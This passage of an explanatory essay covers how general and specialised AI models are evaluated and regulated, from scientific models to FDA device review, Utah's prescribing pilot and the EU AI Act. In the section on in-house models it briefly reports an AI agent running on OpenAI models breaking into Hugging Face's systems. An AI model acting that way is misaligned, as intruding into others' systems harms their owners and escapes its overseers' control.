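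A later DeepMind model, GenCast, produces many possible forecasts instead of one. In a 2024 comparison, it beat the leading conventional system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97 percent of 1,320 measures. The centre has run its own AI model alongside its physical simulation since February 2025. These AI models are much faster than a simulation, but they have generally relied on conventional methods to turn scattered observations into a complete estimate of the atmosphere's starting state.

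Weather models are also becoming broader. Microsoft's Aurora, published in *Nature* in 2025, was pretrained on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned separately for air pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclone paths and detailed weather forecasts. A general chatbot can explain a forecast, or run one of these models if given access, but it does not produce the forecast itself.

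Models that predict protein structure have also become broader. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's breakthrough system from 2020, was built for one task. It takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, together with related sequences from other species, and predicts the position of each atom. The related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, so one model now handles several problems that used to need separate programs.

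Biologists are adopting language models without giving up specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledged using specialised AI tools. Biologists probably use language models mostly for writing, coding and searching the literature, which AlphaFold cannot do.

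### General models trained on scientific data

Scientific data may not always need a separate model, even though weather and proteins have their own. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a general model on the data a specialised model would use. *Intern-S1-Pro* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, which has a trillion weights, answers ordinary questions, writes code and handles more than 100 specialised scientific tasks.

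The Shanghai team compared Intern-S1-Pro with a smaller, specialised model that other researchers had built to predict the properties of DNA, RNA and proteins from their sequences. Both models were trained on the same underlying biological data, although the Shanghai team had rewritten it as more fluent text. Across 21 tasks, Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and the specialised model 39.24. The specialised model did better on four tasks, including identifying families of RNA, where it scored 63 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 35. Nearly half of the difference between the averages comes from two tasks, predicting how brightly a protein glows and what reaction an enzyme speeds up.

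Zou and colleagues credit Intern-S1-Pro's size and its stronger general reasoning. Their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two, because they did not train an equally large model on biology alone. Scientific and general text also interfered with each other during training, so the team put a different instruction in front of each kind to keep them apart. They argue that a model covering many sciences needs to be large for the same reason that a translation model covering hundreds of language pairs does. This fits Dalla Riva's point that a general model can perform worse than a specialist if it is too small.

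General-purpose models did poorly on the same benchmark without training on the biological data. GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0, far below even the small specialised model. Although DNA sequences are written in letters, training on ordinary text does little to prepare a model for them. Newer general-purpose models may do better.

A second comparison seems to contradict this one. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on SEE, a set of 1,116 questions about laboratory results in chemistry, biology and materials science. Most of the questions include images, such as microscope pictures or spectra, and a correct answer must follow from the evidence shown. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent and the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0 percent. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 percent, and the best specialised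 model scored 29.0 percent.

All four specialised models in SEE belong to the Intern family. One of them, Intern-S1-Pro, counts as the generalist in the Shanghai comparison, since it is general compared with a program that only reads biological sequences, though specialised in science compared with Gemini. The averages are also weak evidence about specialisation, because they compare four models from one laboratory with the products of much richer companies. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size and training. Most of them work at Alibaba, which makes several of the general models in the test.

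The two results are compatible because the tests require different abilities. In the biology benchmark, models must predict properties of sequences, which they can hardly do without training on many similar examples. In SEE, they must say what a particular figure shows, and the most common kind of error was misreading it, for instance by taking the wrong value from a curve. Training on more scientific text does little to fix such errors.

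## Medical device approval

Companies usually need a regulator's permission before they can sell software for diagnosing or treating patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of this software as medical devices. It judges a device against its *intended use*, the stated purpose, users and conditions for which the maker wants to sell it. This works well for a system with one job, but in 2026 the FDA was still working out how to apply it to systems that can discuss any illness.

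### IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and eventually cause blindness. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. IDx-DR lets an ordinary doctor's office check for the disease without an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis on its own.

A member of staff takes two photographs of each eye. The software first checks whether the pictures are good enough. It then runs separate detectors, mostly neural networks, for different kinds of damage, such as small haemorrhages. It combines their outputs into a single yes-or-no result for whether it detected more than mild disease.

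*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the finished software and denied IDx access to it until the data were final. The practices' own staff, none of whom had photographed an eye before, took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre graded these without seeing the software's results.

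The study had complete results for 819 people. The readers found more than mild disease in 198 of them, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of those. It cleared 556 of the other 621. After planned statistical adjustments, its *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients it detects, was 87.2 percent, and its *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease it clears, was 90.7 percent. Both exceeded the targets the researchers had set beforehand, which were 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity.

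The targets were less strict than they sound, because the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true sensitivity could be a little under 85 percent.

### Why the trial supports only one use

The FDA authorised IDx-DR to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. These limits closely follow the trial, which excluded groups such as people with blurred vision or past retinal treatment. The results therefore do not show how well the software works for those groups.

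Sensitivity also depends on who takes the pictures and which patients are photographed. An almost identical version of the software had detected 97 percent of cases in a laboratory dataset, about ten percentage points more than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the difference to the trial's less experienced photographers, stricter standard of comparison and less selective choice of patients. A clinic that changed its camera or its patients could see a similar change in sensitivity.

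The trial was not designed to test whether IDx-DR could detect other eye diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. It checked only for diabetic eye disease, so those results may have been correct, but a patient could easily take a negative result to mean that their eyes were healthy.

### The arithmetic of testing many uses

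The sensitivity estimate comes from just 198 diseased patients. For a proportion p measured on n patients, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

A result of 173 out of 198 (87.4%) has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points. To show with the same margin that a general medical chatbot can recognise each of 1,000 conditions, a company would need 198 patients per condition, or about 198,000 cases. With only ten patients per condition, the margin for each would be about 21 points.

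Some of these patients could count toward more than one condition. If each condition affected one person in a thousand, a group of 198,000 people would contain about 198 patients with each condition. But each person would need an expert examination for all 1,000 conditions. The IDx-DR trial needed specialist photographers and three readers to check for a single condition.

The company could instead test 198 cases drawn at random from all the conditions. That would measure the chatbot's average sensitivity about as precisely as the IDx-DR trial measured sensitivity for one disease, but it would not show how sensitivity varies between conditions. An average of 87 percent could mean that the chatbot catches 87 percent of the cases of every condition, or that it catches every case of 870 conditions and none of the other 130.

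Rare but serious failures are harder still to rule out. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 300 tests without a dangerous answer, the rate could still be 1 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a service with a million conversations a day would produce 100 dangerous ones.

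The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question about chest pain provide much less evidence than 300 independent tests. Conversations are also harder to test because each reply depends on what came before. If each patient message could take ten clinically different forms, a conversation with six patient messages would have a million versions.

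### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use *generative AI*, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The paper sets no policy, and the FDA describes it on its web page as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to do what it discusses. Even so, it is the most detailed account of how the FDA might deal with general-purpose models.

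The FDA begins by explaining that reviewers have traditionally relied on testing a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs. With generative AI, the agency says, the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

It also lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use as a risk. A patient might ask a chatbot what a blood sugar reading means and, five messages later, ask how much insulin to take. The conversation has moved from general information to treatment, although the maker has not changed the product or its label. The FDA is therefore considering whether to evaluate conversational devices using whole, realistic conversations.

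Another weakness of intended use is that it depends on what a maker chooses to sell. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, even though people ask them for medical advice and some use them as therapists. A company needs clearance for a product built only for insulin dosing but generally not for a chatbot that will discuss insulin among other topics, so the broader product can face less scrutiny for the same conversation.

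### Two measures of risk

The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on a grid. The horizontal axis shows how independently the software acts, from giving information, to telling someone what to do, to acting on its own. The vertical axis shows how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces several of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat without a doctor ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one. Adding "talk to your doctor" to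 an instruction would not make it count as only information.

The same output may be riskier when shown to a patient than to a specialist, who is more likely to spot a mistake. A device can also fail by being too cautious, since sending everyone to the emergency department does harm.

The grid is sensible, but a company could not yet use it to plan a trial. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA did not say how much evidence it would want in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing device risk classes in US law. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them.

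### Competency tests and clinical confirmation

To decide whether a device is ready for sale, the FDA is considering an approach loosely based on how doctors qualify. The device would first take a set of tests without patients, which the agency calls benchmarking. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

| Group | Examples of what testers would check |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising an emergency, staying within the device's scope when a user pushes it to go further, expressing uncertainty |
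| Clinical proficiency | Following current guidelines, asking the right follow-up questions, calculating doses, explaining results clearly |
| Generalizability | Giving consistent answers to reworded questions, working for people with different accents or levels of literacy |
| Agentic conduct, for devices that carry out tasks in several steps | Noticing that a tool has failed, waiting for human approval before an irreversible action |

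These tests would use the version of the device that users will get. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that evaluating only the underlying model's capabilities would probably not be enough, because instructions, search, safety filters and screen design all affect what a user sees.

*Clinical confirmation* would follow, with methods that depend on the risk. A company might test the device on past patients' records, or run it alongside a clinic's staff without showing them its answers. It might hire actors to play patients, or have clinicians judge how the device handles real cases. For the riskiest uses, the company might need a study that follows new patients, possibly with random assignment. Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. The FDA has not settled how many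 cases such a comparison would need.

Competency tests reduce the coverage problem by assuming that skills carry over. If a device handles drug interactions well in several hundred varied cases, testers infer that it will probably handle others well. This is reasonable, but it means that testers don't measure performance on each condition, and the inference is weakest for conditions unlike any in the test. The agency also acknowledges that companies may have trained their models on published test questions.

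### Monitoring and changes after release

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker then monitors it closely. Wilson Sonsini describes three ways to monitor a device: repeating the benchmark tests on a schedule, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for changes in the patients, data or model that might make the device worse.

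Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a trial before release tests only one version of the software, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Trials also cost money before a company has any sales. But monitoring finds failures only after patients have encountered them, and sampling may miss rare ones. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous error and clinicians review 200 a week, they will see about one such error a year.

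It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are already looser than they should be and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. The FDA has nevertheless begun testing a similar approach in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts companies from authorisation before sale while letting them collect data from real use.

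IDx could freeze its software for a trial, but a company that rents a general-purpose model may not be able to. The provider can update the model, and the device may then behave differently. The FDA is considering a range of responses, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A company might only have to keep internal records of some changes, but might need permission in advance for others. A middle option, which the FDA already uses, is a *predetermined change control plan*. The agency approves a list of future changes and the tests each must pass, and the company can then make those changes without a new application.

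Device makers also know little about how the models they rent were built. The FDA has suggested a voluntary master file, in which a model's provider would confidentially give the agency details such as the model's architecture, training data sources and known medical failures, and the provider's commitments to announce updates. With the provider's permission, device makers could refer to the file without seeing its contents. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

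The FDA recognises that a provider with many other customers has little reason to volunteer such information. A device maker might get more from a contract that lets it stay on one version of a model and requires notice of changes.

The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal guidance could take years. In 2019 it published a discussion paper on AI devices in general, and Covington notes that the main guidance documents came years later.

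### What the FDA cleared for UpDoc

On June 25, 2026, the company UpDoc announced the first FDA-cleared "clinical AI platform" for real-time patient care. It said it used language models to talk to patients, but the FDA's records describe something much narrower.

The only clearance in those records, a letter from the FDA (2025), is dated December 23, 2025, six months before the announcement. It covers an app that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician first enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the rules for adjusting them. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, doses and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. The software then calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules. If the patient mentions a symptom the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

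UpDoc did no clinical testing for this clearance. It used a common route in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin calculator called d-Nav. The evidence consisted of software, cybersecurity and usability tests. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* also approves a change control plan, which allows UpDoc to make changes such as adding languages or new types of insulin. Every change must keep the dosing logic *deterministic*, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

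Neither document mentions a language model. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) raised the possibility that UpDoc was announcing a newer clearance, but the September statement makes that unlikely. UpDoc may use a language model for the conversation while the FDA regards the device as a dose calculator, but the public records do not show whether this is the case.

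If a language model runs the conversation, the design keeps it from inventing a dose, but it could still record the wrong facts. A patient might say that her blood sugar was 115 before breakfast and 180 after, and the model might record 180 as the reading before breakfast. The calculator would then apply the clinician's rules to the wrong number. This kind of error is much easier to test for than errors in open-ended medical advice, because each reading has a correct value and a correct place in the record.

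### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is letting software choose a treatment, which goes further than the FDA's clearance of UpDoc. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The state approved two other pilots at about the same time, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

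The 3/n rule shows roughly how much the early stages can establish. If the physician finds no harmful prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. If there are none after 500 patients, it could still be about 0.6 percent. A rate of 0.6 percent may be acceptable for skin treatments, which rarely do serious harm, but it would be far too high for insulin. The result also depends on how carefully the physician checks each prescription, and that care may slip after dozens of sensible ones in a row.

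Utah's involvement also reflects a division in US law between the states, which license doctors, and the FDA, which regulates products. Software that prescribes is a product that does part of a doctor's work. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

### Operating envelopes and medical licences

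Safety engineers have a more basic objection to approving general-purpose systems through competency tests. Heidy Khlaaf, who has worked on the safety of critical systems, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that nobody can properly assess a system's risks without defining where and how it will operate. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Engineers can then list what might go wrong within those limits, estimate how likely each hazard is, and check that the safeguards are adequate. They cannot complete such a list for a chatbot that accepts any question from anyone, or tell whether their tests resemble its future use.

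The usual reply is that society already approves doctors, who are general-purpose decision makers. No medical school tests a student on every disease or combination of diseases. Students pass exams, treat patients under supervision, and gain independence gradually. The FDA cites several proposals to treat AI similarly, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. Eglovitch reports that such proposals also include periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

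The comparison with doctors has merit, and software is in some ways easier to test than a person. A company can run it through 100,000 simulated patients in a week, or give it the same case 50 times to see whether its answer changes. But exams tell us a lot about doctors partly because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can manage a complicated pregnancy will not be confused by the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, but that order slightly affected GPT-4's answers despite its high exam scores. A flaw in one model can also affect patients at every clinic that uses it, rather than only one doctor's patients.

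Medical licences are also less open-ended than the analogy suggests. A licence may cover all of medicine, but a hospital decides which procedures each surgeon may perform, and doctors are expected to refer patients whose problems are outside their competence. Doctors therefore also work within limits, although colleagues and professional judgment set many of them.

The engineers have the stronger argument for systems that act without a doctor, at least for now. UpDoc and Nolla each work within an envelope that limits what the software can do more than what patients can say. A patient can describe her acne in any words, but she can only receive a prescription from a short list. Supervised practice is a good way to decide when to add treatments to the list, provided that the evidence applies to the new treatment. Results from five hundred patients treated with creams would be poor evidence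 that the same system could safely prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

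## The EU AI Act

EU lawmakers faced the same difficulty as the FDA, but in a law that covers nearly every industry. At first, the AI Act's rules depended on what each AI system was for. General-purpose models became popular while the law was still under negotiation, and lawmakers added a second set of rules for the models themselves.

### Sorting systems by purpose

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, sorted AI systems by *intended purpose* in its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021). This concept is close to the FDA's intended use. The Commission proposed banning a few purposes, such as social scoring by governments, and listed others as high-risk, including marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring people's credit. Most other systems would face few new rules or none.

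The provider of a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, train it on data that represented the people it would assess, and state how accurate it was. A company selling a credit-scoring program could do this because it knew who would apply for loans and what counted as a mistake.

GPT-3, which was already on sale, did not fit this approach. OpenAI had not built it for credit scoring or any other use on the Act's high-risk list, so on a literal reading the model was not high-risk and OpenAI had no obligations. A company that turned it into a loan product would have had to meet all the requirements for a model it could not inspect. If lawmakers had instead counted every foreseeable use, GPT-3 would have been high-risk for marking exams, recruiting and scoring credit, and OpenAI would have had to test it for each use on data about the relevant people.

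### The drafts of 2021 to 2023

National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council, whose presidency rotates every six months. Slovenia, which held it in late 2021, chose the literal reading. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) stated that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose, and that selling or using one should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Its examples of such systems, reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), included speech recognition, translation and question answering. The rules would apply only once somebody put such a system to a high-risk use.

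France reversed this six months later. The Council of the EU's *French compromise proposal* (2022) covered general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and required their providers to help the companies building the final products comply. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), these providers would have had only some of the usual duties. Under the Czech presidency, the Council of the EU's *AI Act third Presidency compromise* (2022) then gave general-purpose systems a separate part of the law. The position governments adopted that December left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk requirements would apply to these systems. It also let providers avoid those requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions.

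OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a week earlier. Its popularity took EU legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The European Parliament responded by regulating the model as well as the system around it. It borrowed the term "foundation model" from the Stanford group and closely followed their definition, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). The new duties fell on the models' providers, not the organisations using them, as Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) explains. Providers of systems like ChatGPT would also have to disclose that their output came from AI, guard against illegal content and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their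 training data. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) records the June 2023 vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

Late that year France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models and argued for self-regulation. The compromise kept the 2021 scheme for systems and added a separate chapter for models. In a note, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed that national authorities supervise the systems and a new AI Office within the Commission supervise the models. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024.

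### Duties for model providers

The final law defines a general-purpose AI model without mentioning its purpose. The model must show "significant generality", be able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be capable of becoming part of many other systems (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). "Significant generality" is vague, so the Commission issued guidelines with a simpler test. Under these guidelines, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). A weather model such as GraphCast doesn't qualify, however much computing it used, because it can't generate language.

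The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties of every provider of such a model:

- keep technical documentation, including how the company trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and to meet their own legal duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
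- publish a summary of the training data

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights public, can skip the first two requirements. This exception does not apply to models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most advanced capabilities. Providers of those models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft and attack.

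The law does not specify how to do any of this. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that does not sign the code has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies with the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

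### The computing threshold

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. A common estimate for a language model is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Training uses about six operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. That would make it a general-purpose model today, but it is only about one-thirtieth of the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A model with 100 billion weights would reach that amount after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

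Computing power is convenient for regulators because a company can calculate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a poor measure of danger. Training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The threshold also does not count computation after training, such as what o1-ioi used to write thousands of programs for each olympiad subtask.

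A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk, and it must update the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the July 2026 version of the law.

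### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank rents a language model from an AI company and builds a system that reads loan applications and scores each applicant. Credit scoring is one of the high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The AI company is the provider of the model. The bank is the provider of the scoring system, because it built it, and also the deployer, because it uses it. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and its later amendments divide the work as follows:

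| Who | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Provider of the model | The documentation, copyright and training-data duties; the systemic-risk duties if they apply; a written agreement with the bank on information, technical access and help |
| Bank, as builder | Provider of the high-risk system | Manage risks, check the data, test accuracy, keep logs, design for human oversight, and assess whether the system meets the requirements |
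| Bank, as user | Deployer of the high-risk system | Assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor it, assess its effects on people's rights, tell applicants about it and explain decisions on request |

If the bank instead bought a finished scoring product from a software firm, the firm would take over the builder's duties and the bank would keep only the duties of a user.

Suppose the bank runs 2,000 old applications through the system twice, changing only the names, and finds that foreign-sounding names lower the score. The bank can hide the names, reword its prompt or switch to another model, but it cannot correct the weights. The AI company did not have to look for this fault, because its duties do not include testing the model for credit scoring.

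The written agreement is supposed to close this gap. The rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires the two companies to specify what the bank needs to comply fully. A large bank may be able to negotiate for test access and notice of updates, but a small lender will probably have to accept standard terms.

Roles can be harder to assign in real supply chains. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and the bank could easily be a fine-tuner, integrator and deployer at once. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) argues that these chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the law suggest.

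### Changing the purpose or the model

A company can also become a provider without intending to. Suppose the bank licenses a general-purpose office chatbot, and its loan department starts pasting in applications and asking for credit scores. The bank has changed the chatbot's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, so the bank takes on the provider's duties. A company also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

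The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it has to help the new provider. Since the amendments of July 2026, this help has explicitly included sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use. The exception is fair to a company whose customer ignored a warning, but it also rewards companies for prohibiting uses they know are common.

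A separate rule covers modifying the model itself. Not every fine-tuned model counts as a new one, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its modification used more than a third of the original's computation. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the bank would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, which no bank is likely to do. This spares thousands of small companies a lot of paperwork. But computation is only a rough guide to how much a model has changed, since fairly modest fine-tuning more than doubled the olympiad score of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Nano.

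### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties for model providers began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a Commission document, describes technical discussions with companies as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve.

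Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The office may not be able to check the answers thoroughly. According to Soares, it had 145 staff in July, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The office has to supervise companies that each employ thousands of people.

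The rules for high-risk systems are much further behind. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes this delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' stage") (2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their national contact points, which were due the previous August. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), most high-risk rules, including those for credit scoring, now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028.

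Most of the table therefore does not yet bind the bank. The AI company must already document its model so that the bank can meet its duties as a builder, but those duties do not start for another year. Data protection and consumer credit law still apply to the bank.

### Models used only in-house

In July 2026 an AI agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš warns companies not to assume that such models fall outside the Act.

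The duties generally begin when a company places a model on the EU market, which the Commission interprets to include some internal use. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model is exempt only if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A company that used an unreleased model to run its public chatbot service would probably not be exempt.

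The Act is less clear about a model that only helps with research. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but it also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. An unreleased model that designs its own successor seems to fit both descriptions. Recitals guide courts but do not create duties, so a company would have a reasonable argument that its research model is exempt. That argument would be weaker if the model also did everyday work for the business.

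### Regulating uses, models or companies

The 2021 proposal reflected the reasonable view, which still has many supporters, that governments should regulate how people use AI because the harm arises from its use. The same model can write a birthday poem and refuse someone a mortgage, but only the mortgage decision needs regulatory oversight. Banking supervisors also understand loans better than an AI office does. But as the bank's test with names shows, a deployer may find a fault it cannot fix, and every other lender using the model would have to find the same fault again. Some harm also involves no deployer with a declared purpose, as when an AI company's own research model breaks into another company's systems.

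Financial advice falls into a similar gap. In July 2026 Sheldon Mills, an executive director at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said the country should consider whether to regulate the models behind tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He said more than a quarter of UK consumers already trust these tools for financial advice (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). Many don't realise that they lack the protections they would have with a regulated adviser. Mills also warned that financial firms' reliance on a few technology providers could put the whole system at risk. Supporters of use-based rules could answer the first point by extending the legal definition of financial advice to chatbots. The second is harder for them to answer, because banks that each use a model responsibly may still all depend on the same one.

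Regulating models puts the duty on the company that can change the weights, and one correction then reaches every product built on the model. The main objection is that a model's risk depends heavily on the product around it. A rule strict enough for the most dangerous use would also burden harmless uses such as writing a poem, and a threshold based on training compute is a crude way to choose which models need strict rules.

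The EU's newest ban avoids part of this objection. Since December 2, 2026, providers may not market an AI system intended to generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems intended for other purposes if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A provider with good safeguards can still sell an image generator for other uses. This approach works when lawmakers can describe the harm precisely, which would be much harder for "bad financial advice".

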